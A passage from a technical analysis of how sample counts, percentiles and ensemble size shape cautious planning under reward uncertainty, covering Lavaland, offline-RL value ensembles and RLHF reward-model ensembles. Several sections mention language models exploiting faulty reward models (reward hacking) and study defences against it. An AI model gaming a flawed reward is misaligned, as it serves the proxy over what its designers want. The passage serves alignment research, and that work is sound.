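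Anyone who wants the limit has no reason to sample, since LPAL finds it with two constraints per feature instead of one per draw. But several policies can tie at the limit. Syed and colleagues ran LPAL and the earlier game-theoretic algorithm, which has the same objective, on three driving experts who were each good at only one thing. With true weights chosen at random, LPAL's policies scored on average 1.0 to 1.6 points lower than the earlier algorithm's, while the experts scored between 6.3 and 8.3. Syed and colleagues suggest that several policies beat the expert and LPAL does not pick well among them.

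### A normal posterior

If the posterior over weights is normal with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ, no plan with an uncertain return has a finite boundary. The boundary therefore cannot rank such plans, but the sampled minimum still can, because on average it equals the mean return minus γ_N standard deviations. The following argument is again a derivation. As N grows, γ_N increases without limit while the mean stays fixed. Dividing the expression by γ_N preserves the ranking of the plans and makes the mean's contribution approach zero. In the limit, the planner minimises the spread of the return and uses the mean return only to break ties.

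This limit takes far more samples to reach than the one on the sphere. Suppose the only safe route crosses 40 cells of dirt and always scores −40. The shortcut's return has mean −8 and standard deviation 2, so its worst case falls below −40 only when γ_N exceeds 16, which takes around 10^57 draws. At any sample count a computer can handle, a large enough difference in mean return will outweigh the spread.

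More of the evidence also still matters in the normal case. Demonstrations don't change the support, but they shrink Σ for the combinations of weights they inform, and Σ determines the ranking even in the limit. With a baseline, the relevant spread is that of the difference in return, which is zero when the planner matches the baseline. The planner therefore still ends up copying the baseline if it can. If it can't, it accepts mismatches on features whose weights have little uncertainty.

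*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* gives a worst case of the same form. Over the confidence set, it equals the estimated return minus a multiple of a spread, after subtracting a reference vector. The multiplier depends on the amount of data and the chosen confidence level, rather than on N as in the sampled minimum.

The table gives the limits for the two routes in the lava example. Where there is a baseline, it is ten cells of dirt and no lava.

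| Reward hypotheses in the support | Baseline | Shortcut | Detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of length 1 | none | −6.3 | −12 | shortcut |
| All weights of length 1 | ten dirt, no lava | −4.5 | −2 | detour |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | none | −6 | −12 | shortcut |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | ten dirt, no lava | −4 | −2 | detour |
| Dirt weight −1, lava weight normal | none | −∞ | −12 | detour |

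### Why the zero point matters

The choice of zero point for the features does not affect which plan maximises average return, because adding the same vector φ₀ to every plan's feature counts adds the same amount, w̄·φ₀, to every average. Under the worst-case rule, the added amount w·φ₀ differs between hypotheses, so it can change which hypothesis is worst for a plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. If they shift the features so that the second action's are all zero, its reward is zero under every weight vector in the posterior. The planner then picks the first action only if it is better under every one of those weight vectors, so it nearly always picks the second. If they shift the features so that the first action's are all zero instead, the planner favors the first.

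In the lava example, with the detour as the zero point, the shortcut returns 6 plus twice the lava weight. The robot takes the detour if any sampled lava weight is below −3, as in the original example. With the shortcut as the zero point, the robot takes the detour only if every sampled lava weight is below −3. This has a probability of 2.3% with one draw and is practically impossible with ten, so extra draws make the robot more certain to cross the lava. A larger N makes the planner less likely to leave its baseline, which is cautious only if the baseline is safe.

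Evidence from training does not settle where the zero should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features in the training environment by the same vector leaves the posterior unchanged, so the planner learns only about differences between behaviours. The work on human comparisons gives an example in which this causes trouble. Two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Because they share the first feature, comparing them gives no information about its weight, however often people do it. A planner without a reference vector can therefore give the first action an arbitrarily large penalty for uncertainty that has no bearing on the choice. Subtracting (1, 0) from both cancels the shared feature and keeps the penalty at 1 or less. The paper's rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

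Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. One gives the initial state a value of zero under every hypothesis, so a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. Another uses the average feature counts that the designed reward produces in training, and the robot falls back on reproducing those. The last subtracts a different number for each hypothesis,

c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ,

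which is a smoothed version of the best return available under w_i. It makes the planner look for a trajectory that compares fairly well with the alternatives whichever hypothesis is true. If we replace the smoothed maximum with the exact one and let the support be the unit sphere, the limit is minus the distance to the farthest available plan. The planner then chooses a plan in the middle of those on offer, a result that again comes from derivation and not from the paper.

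Training feature counts were the best baseline in a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually left the robot a route much like those it had in training, and they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. The limits above suggest another reason for caution, because training routes contain no lava, and a robot that merely imitated their feature counts would avoid lava without inferring anything about rewards. If the main experiment used this baseline, as the purpose of the comparison suggests, some of its success may be due to imitation.

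### Improbable catastrophes

Someone could accept all this and still argue that the method should converge to the support boundary. On this view, if lava might destroy the robot, a worst case should include that possibility however improbable it is, and stopping at ten draws is negligent because those draws will probably miss it.

Sampling can easily miss a particular catastrophe. Even a hundred draws will miss a hypothesis of probability 1% more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met a version of this problem in Lavaland, where taking the minimum separately at each step was much more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory. They suspect the sample was the cause, because the step-by-step rule can use a different draw to capture the worst case for each type of cell, while the whole-trajectory rule needs a single draw that is bad for every type at once.

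A designer who thinks a catastrophe should count however improbable it is can add that hypothesis to the sampled set by hand, which adds one constraint to the linear program, or can forbid plans that enter lava. Either way, the protection does not depend on the number of samples, N. Syed and Schapire's driving learner benefited from this kind of built-in knowledge. Even with no expert to watch, it avoided every collision, because the permitted reward functions never favoured collisions.

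With unlimited samples, by contrast, the worst case is taken over every hypothesis in the support, and many of these cancel the protection she wanted. On the full unit sphere, dirt is the catastrophe under some hypotheses. The detour crosses more dirt, so the robot goes over the lava. Brown and colleagues make a related complaint about planning only for improbable events, and give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

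A designer who lists catastrophes by hand cannot forbid one they have forgotten, such as lava. Sampling can help with such hazards if the prior includes them. But the planner then has no list of catastrophes, and someone has to decide how improbable a hypothesis must be before the planner ignores it.

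## How the chosen plan changes as samples are added

Every plan's sampled minimum can fall without changing the planner's choice. Suppose two routes each cross two cells of lava, but one crosses six cells of dirt and the other eight. The same sampled lava weight is the worst for both, so the first route stays exactly 2 points ahead at every N. The choice changes only when one plan's minimum falls faster than another's, and the minimum usually falls faster for the plan with the more uncertain return.

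### A known road and an untested shortcut

Suppose a known road returns 0 under every reward hypothesis, and an untested shortcut has a normally distributed return with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. This is the lava example again, with the detour as the zero point and every return divided by two. The road's sampled minimum is always 0, so the planner takes the shortcut exactly when all N of the shortcut's sampled returns are above 0. Each one is above 0 with probability 0.977, which gives

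P(shortcut) = 0.977^N.

| | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the planner takes the shortcut | 98% | 79% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two planners with separate samples choose differently | 4% | 33% | 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Average return of the chosen plan | 1.95 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Chance of doing worse than the road | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

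In the top row, the planner usually takes the shortcut with ten samples and the road with a hundred, although the posterior is the same.

The second row shows how much the choice depends on the random seed. At N = 30, two engineers who run the same code on the same map will get different routes half the time. Such disagreements are more common with 30 draws than with 10, and they become rare again only when N is so large that nearly every sample contains a bad return. A planner that used the expected minimum, 2 − γ_N, would not depend on the seed, because it would take the shortcut at every N up to about 27 and the road at every larger N.

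The last two rows show that, if the posterior is right, going from 10 draws to 100 lowers the average return by about 1.4 points and reduces the chance of doing worse than the road from 1.8% to 0.2%. When the shortcut is worse, it is worse by only 0.37 points on average. The added caution is therefore not worthwhile unless the designer shares Hadfield-Menell's suspicion that the posterior understates how bad things can get.

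If the shortcut's average advantage over the road is one standard deviation, the two are equally likely to be chosen at N = 4. With an advantage of two standard deviations, they are equally likely at N = 30, with three at about 510, and with four at about 22,000. Setting N to 500 because the computer can handle it therefore means rejecting most uncertain plans whose average advantage over a plan with a known reward is less than about three standard deviations.

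### Many plans to choose from

With more plans available, the planner can switch to less uncertain ones in stages as N grows. Suppose there is also a gravel track whose return is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.4. At N = 10, the shortcut has the highest expected minimum, 0.46, compared with 0.38 for the track. At N = 30, the track has the highest, 0.18, and at N = 1,000 the road does.

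As draws are added to a single sample, the planner cannot switch back from the road to the shortcut, because the shortcut's minimum never rises. But it can switch back and forth between two uncertain plans, because one new draw may be bad for the shortcut and a later one even worse for the track.

Having many untested plans to choose from makes the planner less cautious. Suppose there are ten shortcuts, each over a different unfamiliar terrain, with independent returns distributed like the original one. At N = 100, the chance that a given shortcut has no bad draw is 10%, but the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 65%. In that case, the planner takes a shortcut that looks safe only because the sample missed its bad hypotheses. The number of separate uncertainties matters more than the number of routes. A thousand routes over the same lava all depend on one weight, so a single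 bad draw of that weight makes all of them look bad.

By the same arithmetic, a robot that draws a new sample of 100 reward functions before each of ten trips has a 65% chance of taking the original shortcut at least once. A robot that keeps its first sample has a 10% chance of taking the shortcut on all ten trips, and otherwise never takes it.

### The minimum at each step

So far each reward hypothesis has scored a whole route. The stricter rule takes the minimum separately at every step and adds up the results. If s_t is the robot's state at step t, the two scores are

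whole route: min_i Σ_t w_i·φ(s_t)

each step: Σ_t min_i w_i·φ(s_t).

The per-step rule has a practical advantage. It gives every state a fixed reward, so ordinary planning methods work again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a preliminary Lavaland comparison that the choice between these two rules mattered more than the choice of baseline. They suspect the whole-route rule did worse because a sample may contain no draw that is bad for every terrain type at once.

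The per-step rule can reach its worst case with far fewer draws than the whole-route rule. Suppose a route crosses three types of terrain, and each type is independently bad under 10% of reward hypotheses. The per-step rule needs a bad draw for each type, but these can be different draws. The chance that N draws include all three is (1 − 0.9^N)³, which reaches 90% at N = 32. The whole-route rule needs a single draw that is bad for all three types. Each draw has a 0.001 probability of this, so a 90% chance takes about 2,300 draws. With five types, a 90% chance takes 37 draws under the per-step rule and about 230,000 under the whole-route rule.

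If the terrain weights are independent, both rules approach the same limit, because the posterior includes hypotheses in which every terrain on the route is bad at once. The per-step rule approaches it with fewer samples, so it behaves like the whole-route rule with a larger N. For a route that crosses one cell each of three terrains with independent normal weights, ten draws under the per-step rule give about the same expected minimum as 160 draws under the whole-route rule. In the lava example, the two rules give identical results because only one weight is uncertain.

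The per-step and whole-route worst cases can disagree permanently when the weights depend on each other. Suppose the designer strongly dislikes either mud or gravel, but the posterior rules out that she dislikes both. A cell of the disliked terrain loses 10 points and a cell of the other loses none. A route with one cell of each returns −10 under both hypotheses, but the per-step rule scores it −20. If a detour loses 15 points, the per-step planner takes it once it has drawn both hypotheses, even though the direct route is better under each of them.

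Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. The per-step rule is stricter even with perfect sampling. If the preliminary comparison counted lava entries, as the main experiment did, a stricter rule could do well because caution does not lower the score. Repeating the comparison with a much larger sample would help separate the explanations, since a gap caused by too few draws should shrink.

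### Ten draws against a hundred in a gridworld

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Panagiotis Liampas varied the number of reward samples. His robot moves through a 12-by-12 gridworld with walls and several goals. It does not know the reward function at first and learns about it by asking which of several candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour in a given environment. A program that knows the true reward function answers in place of a human. After each answer, the robot updates its posterior over reward functions, and the planner draws samples from that posterior.

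Liampas tested four ways of scoring a cell. Two take the lowest reward across 10 or 100 samples. The other two subtract the variance, multiplied by 1 or 100, from the average reward. He lists both the number of samples and the variance coefficient as settings of the risk-averse method, and planners of this kind use the number of samples that way in practice.

He plots regret and variance for each rule against the number of posterior updates, averaging both over a fixed set of test environments. Regret is the true return of a planner that knows the reward function minus that of the cautious planner. Variance is the spread of the chosen route's return over a large set of reward functions from the posterior. The variance penalty with coefficient 1 did best on both measures and reached the optimal policy soonest.

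He also compared that rule with a planner that maximised average reward. While the posterior was still wide, the cautious planner had higher regret and lower variance. Its regret then dropped abruptly when the other planner became optimal. This is expected, because once the posterior has settled on one reward function, all the draws are the same and neither N nor the penalty makes a difference. In the basic version of the experiment, this took about 30 updates.

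The small variance penalty may have succeeded because it was the least cautious of the four rules. If a cell's reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum of ten draws subtracts 1.54σ on average, while the penalty subtracts σ², which is less whenever σ is below 1.54. This could explain the penalty's low regret but not its low variance. The low variance may have more to do with scoring cells separately, since a rule that scores one cell at a time does not directly control the spread of the whole route's return.

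A variance penalty does have one clear advantage over the minimum. Its target does not depend on N, so extra draws only make the estimate more precise. But it has problems of its own:

- It depends on the units of reward. The shortcut with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1 and beats the road. If we multiply all rewards by ten, it scores 20 − 100 = −80 and loses.
- It can reject a plan that is better under every hypothesis. A shortcut whose return is uniform between 1 and 9 has mean 5 and variance 5.3, so it scores below the road's 0. The sampled minimum cannot make this mistake.
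- Adding it up cell by cell can understate the risk. The two lava cells have a variance of 1 each, but their total has a variance of 4 because both depend on the same weight.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* is a small, single-author study of one type of gridworld. Its two sample counts are too few to show how the choice changes with N. In a post about the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Liampas says his PC could not run the ways of choosing questions that needed more computation. The result is a reason to doubt that the minimum is the best way to be cautious, but it is weak evidence for using a coefficient of 1 in other settings.

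### Blindness to success

Liampas describes a failure he calls blindness to success, in which a planner can value certainty so much that it ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. In one of his environments, two cautious planners prefer to stay near the start. One uses the minimum of 100 draws, and the other uses the variance penalty with coefficient 100. He adds that a planner with an extreme variance penalty might even choose a harmful action if it were certain of the reward.

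Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness when they say that their robot avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The minimum ignores how good a plan might be. Suppose a cave returns 50 under 99% of reward hypotheses and −1 under the other 1%, and the robot can also stay put for 0. The maximin planner enters the cave only if none of its N samples includes the loss. The probability of this is 0.99^N, which is 90% at N = 10, 37% at N = 100 and about 0.004% at N = 1,000. These probabilities would be the same if the gain were 50 million instead of 50.

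One remedy is for the robot to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect will be key to dealing with misspecified objectives. Liampas's regret curve supports this, since the robot stopped losing reward to caution once it had learned the reward function. A robot that cannot ask keeps losing reward this way, and loses more as N rises.

### Minima over learned value functions

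Much more experimental evidence on N comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from recorded data without trying out actions. The program uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions, which are neural networks that each estimate the return from taking an action in a given state. The reward is known, so these experiments do not involve reward hypotheses.

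*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) extends soft actor-critic (SAC), which takes the minimum of two value functions, to N value functions and calls the result SAC-N. If the estimates are normally distributed, the expected minimum follows the same formula as for a normal reward posterior, the mean minus γ_N standard deviations. Going from 2 value functions to 500 raises γ_N from 0.56 to 3.04. *UNIQ* (2026) repeats the formula and summarizes it as "more critics means more pessimism", where a critic is a value function.

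An and colleagues also measured the effect by comparing actions typical of the data with random actions, on which the networks disagree more. The extra penalty on the random actions grew with N, just as the shortcut's minimum falls faster than the road's.

The scores improved greatly. The table shows them for three simulated robots that learned from recordings of a mediocre policy, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

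| Task | SAC (two networks) | SAC-N | N used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 55.2 | 67.5 | 10 |
| Walker | −0.3 | 87.9 | 20 |
| Hopper | 0.8 | 100.3 | 500 |
| Average over 18 tasks | 16.2 | 84.5 | 10 to 500 |

An and colleagues tuned N for each robot, and the best values differ by a factor of 50, so a larger N is not always better. They also tried adding networks to conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is already pessimistic because it lowers the value of actions missing from the data. The added pessimism reduced its score on the hopping robot from 61.9 with 2 networks to 54.3 with 50 and 43.7 with 100.

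The number of networks was also a poor guide to how cautious the minimum was. With 50 ordinary networks, SAC-N scored only 7.3 on the hopping task. When An and colleagues added a training term that makes the networks respond differently to small changes in the action, 50 networks scored 101.6. Without that term, the networks' estimates for some unfamiliar actions were too similar for the minimum to penalise those actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble to perform stably.

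*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found the opposite trend. With all the networks trained toward a shared minimum, raising the ensemble from 4 networks to 64 significantly reduced performance on 7 of 12 robot tasks. The paper's own method, MSG, trains each network toward its own target and then subtracts a chosen multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Its performance on those tasks stayed the same as the ensemble grew. The disagreement with An and colleagues may come from a CQL-style penalty. MSG includes this penalty, and the shared-minimum version probably does too, since the two differ by only two lines of code. If so, the drop would resemble the one An and colleagues saw with CQL.

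Using more networks helped MSG on harder maze tasks. On one large maze, its score rose from 46.8 with 4 networks to 72.6 with 64, with the other settings tuned separately for each number of networks. Because MSG sets its degree of pessimism separately, such a gain can come from a better estimate of the uncertainty, without the automatic increase in caution that comes from taking a minimum over more networks.

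Two papers from 2026 fit this reading. In *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which also sets pessimism with a separate coefficient, performance generally improves over small ensemble sizes and then levels off. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* groups its value functions into pairs and compares averaging the pairs' minima with taking the minimum over all the functions. The overall minimum was too pessimistic and held back learning. Averaging the pairs' minima is Cherny and Madan's block procedure with blocks of two, so extra networks do not add caution. For sampled dynamics models, Lin and colleagues prove that averaging over more of the lowest-ranking models never lowers the estimated value.

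Another reason not to assume that SAC-N's gains carry over to reward planning is that errors build up in offline learning. An offline learner cannot test its estimates, and it keeps choosing actions whose value it has overestimated. Each network then learns from targets that contain those errors. Taking the minimum over many networks counteracts this buildup. A planner that draws reward functions from a correct posterior also tends to pick plans whose value its sample overestimates, as with the ten shortcuts, but it does not feed the error back into the posterior.

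### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles of learned reward models are closer to the original problem, because their members give different estimates of what people want. A language model trained with a faulty reward model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a defence called worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest reward in the ensemble. It is meant to prevent over-optimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. A larger ensemble is more likely to include such a member, but it is also more likely to include one that underrates a good answer.

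*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the minimum, taking it over L reward estimates that it treats as independent. It is less clear whether the minimum beats other ways of combining reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that several methods, including worst-case optimization, perform similarly when developers retrain the reward model and the language model in rounds, and suggests choosing between them by how much compute they need.

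In recent tests, ensemble size had small effects. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) picks the best of 16 answers using an ensemble of reward heads, small output layers that each score the answers. The average result on four benchmarks of mathematical and visual reasoning was 56.05 with 10 heads, 56.50 with 20, 56.44 with 50 and 56.57 with 100. The standard deviation between training runs ranged from 0.4 to 1.3 points across the benchmarks. *POETS* (2026) uses an ensemble of language-model policies in place of a posterior over reward functions, and the gains from adding members disappear beyond 8.

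These results do not contradict the road-and-shortcut example, because neither test isolates a pure minimum and an ensemble of similar members changes little as it grows. They show that a hundred reward heads do not always behave like a hundred independent draws from a posterior.

### Ensemble members and posterior draws

A reward hypothesis with 1% posterior probability appears about once in every hundred draws from the posterior. An ensemble isn't guaranteed to represent hypotheses in proportion to their probability. The members of a deep ensemble, like those Ghasemipour and colleagues use, share the same architecture, data and training objective, and differ only in their random initial weights. Their spread shows how much the result of training depends on those weights, which may or may not match the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*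 (2025) builds ten reward models as single linear layers on one shared language model, so each has only 2,048 trainable weights of its own.

Such models can share their mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study ensembles of J reward models or language-model judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ. For the average score, the ensemble is worth only

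J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5 this is 1.8 for ten judges and 1.98 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 2.

Adding judges keeps lowering the expected minimum long after it has stopped improving the average. Suppose the errors are normal, each with standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part, which moves all the scores together, and an individual part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). Only the individual parts spread the scores apart, so the expected minimum lies γ_J σ√(1 − ρ) below the mean. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred judges give about the same expected minimum as 16 independent ones, and a thousand give about the same as 56.

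Yet even a very low minimum does not protect against error that the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to detect this error. If every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were better. The planner would subtract a larger penalty as the ensemble grew and still prefer the long answers. A reward posterior can represent doubt about a shared error if its prior allows for that error, just as the lava weight keeps its full prior spread when the designer has never seen lava.

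An ensemble has such spread only if someone builds it in. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* adds a random, untrained network to each reward head and sets its influence with a coefficient. If the coefficient is too small, the heads lack diversity, and if it is too large, the random network can outweigh what the heads have learned. A minimum over these heads would depend on both the coefficient and the number of heads.

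## Using a percentile instead of the minimum

A planner can hold its caution fixed by scoring each plan on a low percentile of its return distribution instead of its lowest sampled return. The percentile criterion, which finance calls value at risk, starts from a tail fraction q, for example 5%. A plan's score is the return x_q that it falls below with posterior probability q:

F(x_q) = q.

If the posterior is right, the plan's true return is at least x_q with probability 95%. Brown and colleagues define the criterion for posteriors from both inverse reward design and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They write α for 1 − q and give 0.9 to 1 as its typical range in risk-sensitive applications, so q is usually at most 10%. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) applies the criterion to planning problems (Markov decision processes, or MDPs) learned from recorded data.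 It notes that someone who finds the guaranteed return too low can collect more data or choose another strategy before anything goes wrong.

To estimate x_q from a sample, the planner sorts a plan's N returns and takes the k-th smallest, with k close to qN. For q = 5%, this is the 5th smallest of 100 returns or the 50th smallest of 1,000. With 20 returns, k = 1, so the 5% estimate is the same as the minimum.

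### Why k must grow with N

On average, a share k/(N + 1) of the posterior lies below the k-th smallest of the N sampled returns. This follows from the same argument that gave 1/(N + 1) for the minimum. A further draw is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the order, and k of those places lie below the k-th smallest return.

Suppose we sample N reward functions and use the kth-lowest return, with k = qN, to estimate x_q, the return at fraction q of the distribution. As N grows, the share of the return distribution below the kth-lowest sampled return approaches q, and its variation between samples shrinks to zero. The estimate then converges to x_q, provided that the distribution has some probability close to x_q on both sides. Extra draws can move the estimate up or down, as they do for an average.

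If k stays fixed as N grows, the share k/N goes to zero. For example, a designer might guard against outliers by ignoring the four worst returns and planning on the fifth. About 5% of the posterior lies below that return with 100 draws, but only 0.5% does with 1,000 and 0.05% with 10,000. The fifth-smallest return therefore approaches the lower end of the support just as the minimum does, but takes more draws to do so. If a catastrophic hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the chance that it determines the fifth-smallest return is 0.3% with 100 draws and 97% with 1,000. Letting k grow more slowly than N, for example as √N, has the same problem, because k/N still goes to zero.

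A percentile can also fail to converge when a single hypothesis has a probability of exactly q. If q is 5% and a catastrophe has probability 5%, the sampled percentile equals the catastrophic return whenever the catastrophe makes up at least 5% of the N draws. This happens in about half of all samples, however large N is. Choosing a slightly different q solves the problem.

### The error of a sampled percentile

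The number of draws that fall below x_q varies from sample to sample, with mean qN and standard deviation √(Nq(1 − q)). Dividing by N gives the error in the share of returns below x_q. Dividing again by the density f(x_q), which is the rate at which the share changes with the return, gives the approximate standard error of the sampled percentile:

SE ≈ √(q(1 − q)/N) / f(x_q).

For a normal return with standard deviation σ and q = 5%, the standard error of the percentile estimate is 0.21σ at N = 100 and 0.067σ at N = 1,000. For the mean return, the standard errors are 0.10σ and 0.032σ, so the percentile needs about 4.5 times as many draws for the same precision. At q = 1%, where the density is lower, the percentile's standard errors rise to 0.37σ and 0.12σ. These figures assume independent draws.

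The percentile differs most from the minimum when the tail is heavy. For the power-law return with exponent 2, the expected minimum roughly triples in magnitude between N = 100 and N = 1,000. The 5th percentile is −4.5 at every N, and the standard error of its estimate falls from about 1.0 to 0.3 over the same range.

### The road and the shortcut again

The untested shortcut's return is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so its 5th percentile is 2 − 1.645 ≈ 0.36. This is above the known road's guaranteed return of 0, so a planner with a perfect estimate of the percentile takes the shortcut.

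With a finite sample, the planner takes the shortcut when its k-th smallest return is above 0, meaning fewer than k of the N draws are bad. Each draw is bad with probability 2.3%, so the number of bad draws has a binomial distribution. The table gives the chance that the planner takes the shortcut under three rules.

| Return used as the score | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
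| Minimum (k = 1) | 63% | 10% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| Fifth smallest (k = 5) | 99.99% | 92% | 19% | 0.0001% |
| 5% percentile (k = N/20) | 63% | 92% | 99.6% | over 99.999% |

As N grows, the planner comes to choose the road if it uses the minimum or the fifth-smallest return, but the shortcut if it uses the percentile. Two engineers who use the percentile with separate samples choose different routes about 14% of the time at N = 100 and almost never at N = 1,000.

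When the road's return is certain, the percentile criterion selects the shortcut if the posterior probability that it does worse than the road is less than q. The designer can make the robot more cautious by lowering q. At q = 1%, the shortcut's percentile is −0.33, and the planner chooses the road at any large N. This added caution comes from the designer's choice of q, not from using a faster computer to draw more samples.

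A planner that uses the percentile is also less likely than one that uses the minimum to reject an option that does well under most hypotheses. The cave that returns 50 under 99% of hypotheses and −1 under the rest has a 5th percentile of 50. With 100 draws, a planner using the 5th percentile enters the cave 99.7% of the time, compared with 37% for one using the minimum.

### Planning on the k-th lowest of N models

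Guo and colleagues worked out the mathematics of planning on the k-th lowest value for uncertain dynamics, with a known reward. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. Train 100 neural networks on the recorded data. Each network is a candidate model of how the environment responds to actions, and the belief gives all of them equal probability.
2. For a state s and an action a, draw N models from the belief.
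3. Under each model, compute the expected value of what follows, using the current value estimates.
4. Sort these N values and keep the k-th lowest, x_(k).
5. Set the value of taking action a in state s to Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[x_(k)], where r is the known reward, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and E averages over the possible draws of N models.
6. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The update in step 5 is called a backup because it passes the value of later states back to earlier ones. Guo and colleagues prove that the repeated backups converge to one answer. The reweighted belief that gives the same answer in ordinary planning multiplies the probability of a model with value x by a factor proportional to

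F(x)^(k−1) · (1 − F(x))^(N−k).

The formula follows from the fact that a draw with value x ranks k-th only when k − 1 of the other draws lie below it and N − k lie above. The factor is largest where F(x) = (k − 1)/(N − 1). Guo and colleagues use N = 10 and k = 2 as their standard setting, which puts the peak at about the 11th percentile but still gives weight to the models around it. They call the result a soft percentile.

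Their monotonicity theorem states that for any fixed policy the value falls as N grows with k fixed, and rises as k grows with N fixed. An extra model can only lower the k-th lowest value or leave it where it is, while moving up one rank can only raise it or leave it unchanged. To keep the peak at a chosen percentile q, N and k have to grow together:

k = q(N − 1) + 1.

For q = 5%, this gives k = 2 at N = 21, k = 6 at N = 101 and k = 51 at N = 1,001. The average share below the k-th lowest value is 9.1%, 5.9% and 5.1% respectively, and it approaches 5% as N grows. The distribution of the sampled minimum's percentile peaks at 0% for every N.

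As N and k grow by this rule, the reweighted belief narrows until it depends on a single percentile. Guo and colleagues regard this as a defect, because the planner then ignores how a policy performs under all the other models. They also note that the level of pessimism in their design depends on N and not on the number of networks, so training 200 networks instead of 100 could improve the belief without making the robot more cautious.

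### What changing N and k did

Guo and colleagues tested k = 1, 2 and 3 with N = 10, and then N = 5, 10 and 15 with k = 2. Sorting all five combinations by the average share k/(N + 1) puts the two experiments on one scale. The scores are for the true environment, and a score of 100 is expert performance.

| N | k | k/(N + 1) | Hopping robot | Walker | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 33% | 90.2 | 112.7 | 79.8 |
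| 10 | 3 | 27% | 90.8 | 105.1 | 77.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 18% | 106.8 | 94.2 | 75.6 |
| 15 | 2 | 12.5% | 107.3 | 92.1 | 75.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 106.2 | 82.6 | 70.7 |

The walker and the running robot do worse as caution increases, whether through a larger N or a smaller k. The hopping robot needs some caution. Its two lowest scores come from the least cautious settings, and their standard deviations of 25 and 18 points suggest that some training runs failed.

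The pattern fits the idea that N and k affect performance mainly through the percentile they set, but it doesn't test this directly because no two settings share a percentile. The closest pair, N = 15 with k = 2 and N = 10 with k = 1, gave scores 1.1 points apart on the hopping robot, 4.7 on the running robot and 9.5 on the walker. A direct test would raise N and k together and check whether performance stabilizes.

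### A weighted average of the k lowest models

Lin and colleagues object that a single rank offers only a few levels of pessimism and discards what the other models say. With ten models, one can choose the lowest, the second lowest and so on, with nothing in between. Their method, Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief (PhyB), averages the values x_i of the k lowest models with weights proportional to

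exp(−x_i/λ).

Lower values get more weight. A small λ concentrates the weight on the worst model, and a large λ makes the weights nearly equal. The corresponding belief is a mixture of the humped weightings above, one for each rank from 1 to k.

Their monotonicity theorem has the same form as Guo and colleagues' but needs a condition that the single-rank version does not. The constant λ must be at least as large as the spread of values across the models, because raising one model's value also reduces that model's weight. For example, if λ is 1 and two models give the values 0 and 2, the weighted average is 0.24. If the second value rises to 4, the average drops to 0.07, even though neither value fell. Lin and colleagues argue that the condition holds in practice because the k lowest values lie close together.

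PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 datasets and scored best on 12, compared with an average of 88.2 for Guo and colleagues' method. Averaging contributed to this. When Lin and colleagues instead used one model from the lowest k, the hopping robot's score on mediocre data fell from 109.4 to 97.6 and the walker's from 95.5 to 81.3. With N = 10, raising k from 4 to 8 increased all three robots' scores, and the running robot's rose the most, from 95.5 to 111.2. These three tests used recordings that were half expert, where a robot probably needs less caution. Lin and colleagues found that poorer data favoured a smaller λ, which means more pessimism.

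They also say that as the number of models, N, grows without limit, the weighted average settles on a fixed reweighting of the belief. Their argument requires each model's weight to shrink in proportion to 1/N, which happens only if k grows with N. With k fixed at 5, the average drifts towards the bottom of the distribution as N grows, as the fifth-smallest return does in the table of routes.

### Which parts apply to reward hypotheses

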